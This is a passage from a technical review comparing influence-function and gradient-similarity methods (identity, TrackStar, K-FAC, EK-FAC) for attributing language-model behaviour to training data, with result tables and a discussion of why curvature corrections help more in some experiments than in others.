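| Phenomenon | Pairs | Identity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
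| Quantifiers after "there" | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Wh-island effects | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC was the most precise on all four. Comparing it with the identity score nearly isolates the effect of the curvature correction, because both scores use the same gradients and random projections and divide by the lengths of the resulting vectors. This division makes the identity score a cosine of compressed gradients rather than a plain dot product.

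TrackStar's result on wh-islands contradicts Sindlinger and colleagues' claim that the identity is consistently the weakest method, because a curvature correction more than halved precision there. The drop probably occurred because TrackStar also reduces the weight of directions that the queries share. Suppose a query's gradient is (3, 1), where the first direction represents a question with "which" and the second represents the particular words. A training question with different words has gradient (1, 0), and a statement with the same words has gradient (0, 1). The dot products are 3 and 1, so the question ranks first. If the correction cuts the weight of the first direction to a tenth, the scores become 0.3 and 1, and the statement ranks first, which is the wrong order for a grammar test in which every query has the same construction. The same correction is useful for facts, where the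 queries mostly share a template.

TrackStar came first on facts, with K-FAC close behind and the identity last. Even the best precision at 10 was only 35% for the model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and it was lower for the Wikipedia model. The Common Corpus result is based on only the 52 facts that the full model had learned and the filtered one had not.

Influence scores with a full EK-FAC correction don't reliably find the documents that support a fact in larger models either. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found supporting documents among the top 500 for only 30% to 55% of factual queries. In the *DATE-LM* test mentioned earlier, the curvature correction barely raised recall.

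The grammar results have several weaknesses. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and the figures for negative polarity items are based on 33 pairs. The filter for wh-islands was unreliable, since only 62% of the sentences it selected contained the construction, and it missed 38% of the sentences that contained it. Many hits may also reflect shared words. For reflexive pronouns, 96% of K-FAC's hits contained the same pronoun as the query, and BM25 achieved a precision of 100% by matching words alone. Precision also fell substantially for reflexive pronouns and negative polarity items when there was no incorrect sentence to subtract, and someone investigating a real output may not have one.

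In a further experiment, Sindlinger and colleagues computed K-FAC scores in several ways for 16 pairs per phenomenon. One version kept the training gradients uncompressed and simplified the query's gradient instead. Its scores had rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.75 with those of the compressed versions, but its precision at 10 was at most 6 percentage points below the best. Precision at 10 covers only the ten highest-ranked examples, so two methods can rank most of the training data differently and still perform similarly on it.

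This may also explain why correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues mattered in the experiments by Hong and colleagues but not in those by Sindlinger and colleagues. In the grammar tests, average precision was 56.1% for EK-FAC and 55.9% for K-FAC with the same compression and damping. The LDS depends on the scores of all the training examples, so errors that leave the top ten unchanged can still lower it.

### Why the gain from curvature varies

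The improvement over the identity differs widely between experiments, even among those in which a curvature correction helped.

| Experiment and measure | Identity | Corrected | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nautiyal, LDS | 0.586 | 0.641 | 9% |
| Kreer and colleagues, LDS | 0.198 | 0.221 | 12% |
| Sindlinger and colleagues, quantifiers, precision at 10 | 76.7 | 85.5 | 11% |
| Sindlinger and colleagues, reflexive pronouns, precision at 10 | 11.9 | 30.3 | 155% |
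| Chang and colleagues, mean reciprocal rank for facts | 0.266 | 0.290 | 9% |
| Chang and colleagues, rise in probability after one step | 0.65 | 0.85 | 31% |

The percentages are only a rough guide, because the measures have different scales. For example, a precision of 76.7% can't rise by more than 30%.

The two rows from Chang and colleagues use the same model, queries and scores, so only the test differs. Correcting for the covariance of the compressed gradients gave a 9% improvement in retrieving sentences that state a fact and a 31% improvement in the retrieved sentences' effect on the model's answer. A method can therefore improve at finding text that changes a prediction without improving much at finding text that states the fact.

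The second result is surprising, because the plain dot product is supposed to be the accurate first-order estimate of the effect of a single training step. But it doesn't show that a curvature correction would estimate the effect of one plain gradient step better than the dot product does. Chang and colleagues compared cosines, which ignore gradient length, and the optimizer may also have rescaled the gradient before the step.

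Normalisation probably explains part of the disagreement between the other experiments. The dot product that did badly against the PBRF was not normalised, and its top results had no visible connection to the query, as would be expected if a few large gradients dominated the ranking. Taking the cosine removes this problem without curvature correction. The gradient cosine came close to EK-FAC in the experiments on emergent misalignment but was well behind K-FAC on reflexive pronouns. To separate the effects of normalisation and curvature correction, researchers would need to test the dot product, the cosine, and EK-FAC with and without normalisation on the same model.

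Damping gives corrected scores an advantage that has little to do with the quality of the curvature estimate. Heavy damping brings a corrected score close to the dot product, so a researcher who tunes the damping on separate data can make the two nearly equal when curvature doesn't help. The corrected score should then seldom do much worse than the dot product, and a small lead is weak evidence that curvature matters. Tuning can also change the measured gain. With LogIX's PCA compression, the correction raised the LDS by 0.014 at the default damping and by 0.050 after tuning. Two experiments could reach different conclusions about curvature just because one of them used the default.

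Compressing gradients limits what a curvature correction can do. Nautiyal kept 64 numbers per layer and Sindlinger and colleagues kept 4,096, and neither score can use the information that the projection discards. Standard EK-FAC uses uncompressed gradients, so comparing it with a compressed dot product changes both the correction and the compression. The GPT-2 results from Bergson, where EK-FAC had a higher LDS than the compressed TrackStar, have a similar problem. Sindlinger and colleagues found the reverse order for facts, where both methods used compressed gradients.

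The stage of training also affects the comparison. Sindlinger and colleagues trained for a single pass through the data, as developers often do in pretraining. Most of the other language-model experiments used fine-tuning, where a model may see each example several times and come closer to a minimum. The influence function describes a document's effect at a minimum, so its advantage over the dot product should be largest after long training and smallest after a few steps. In the tests of SOURCE on models trained for only three passes, influence functions did worse than TracIn, which supports this prediction.

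The grammar results show that a curvature correction can help find sentences with a given construction after only one pass through the data. However, Sindlinger and colleagues retrained after removing all the sentences that contain a phenomenon, not after removing the sentences each method ranked highest. Their test also counts a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" as an error, although it may have helped the model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself".
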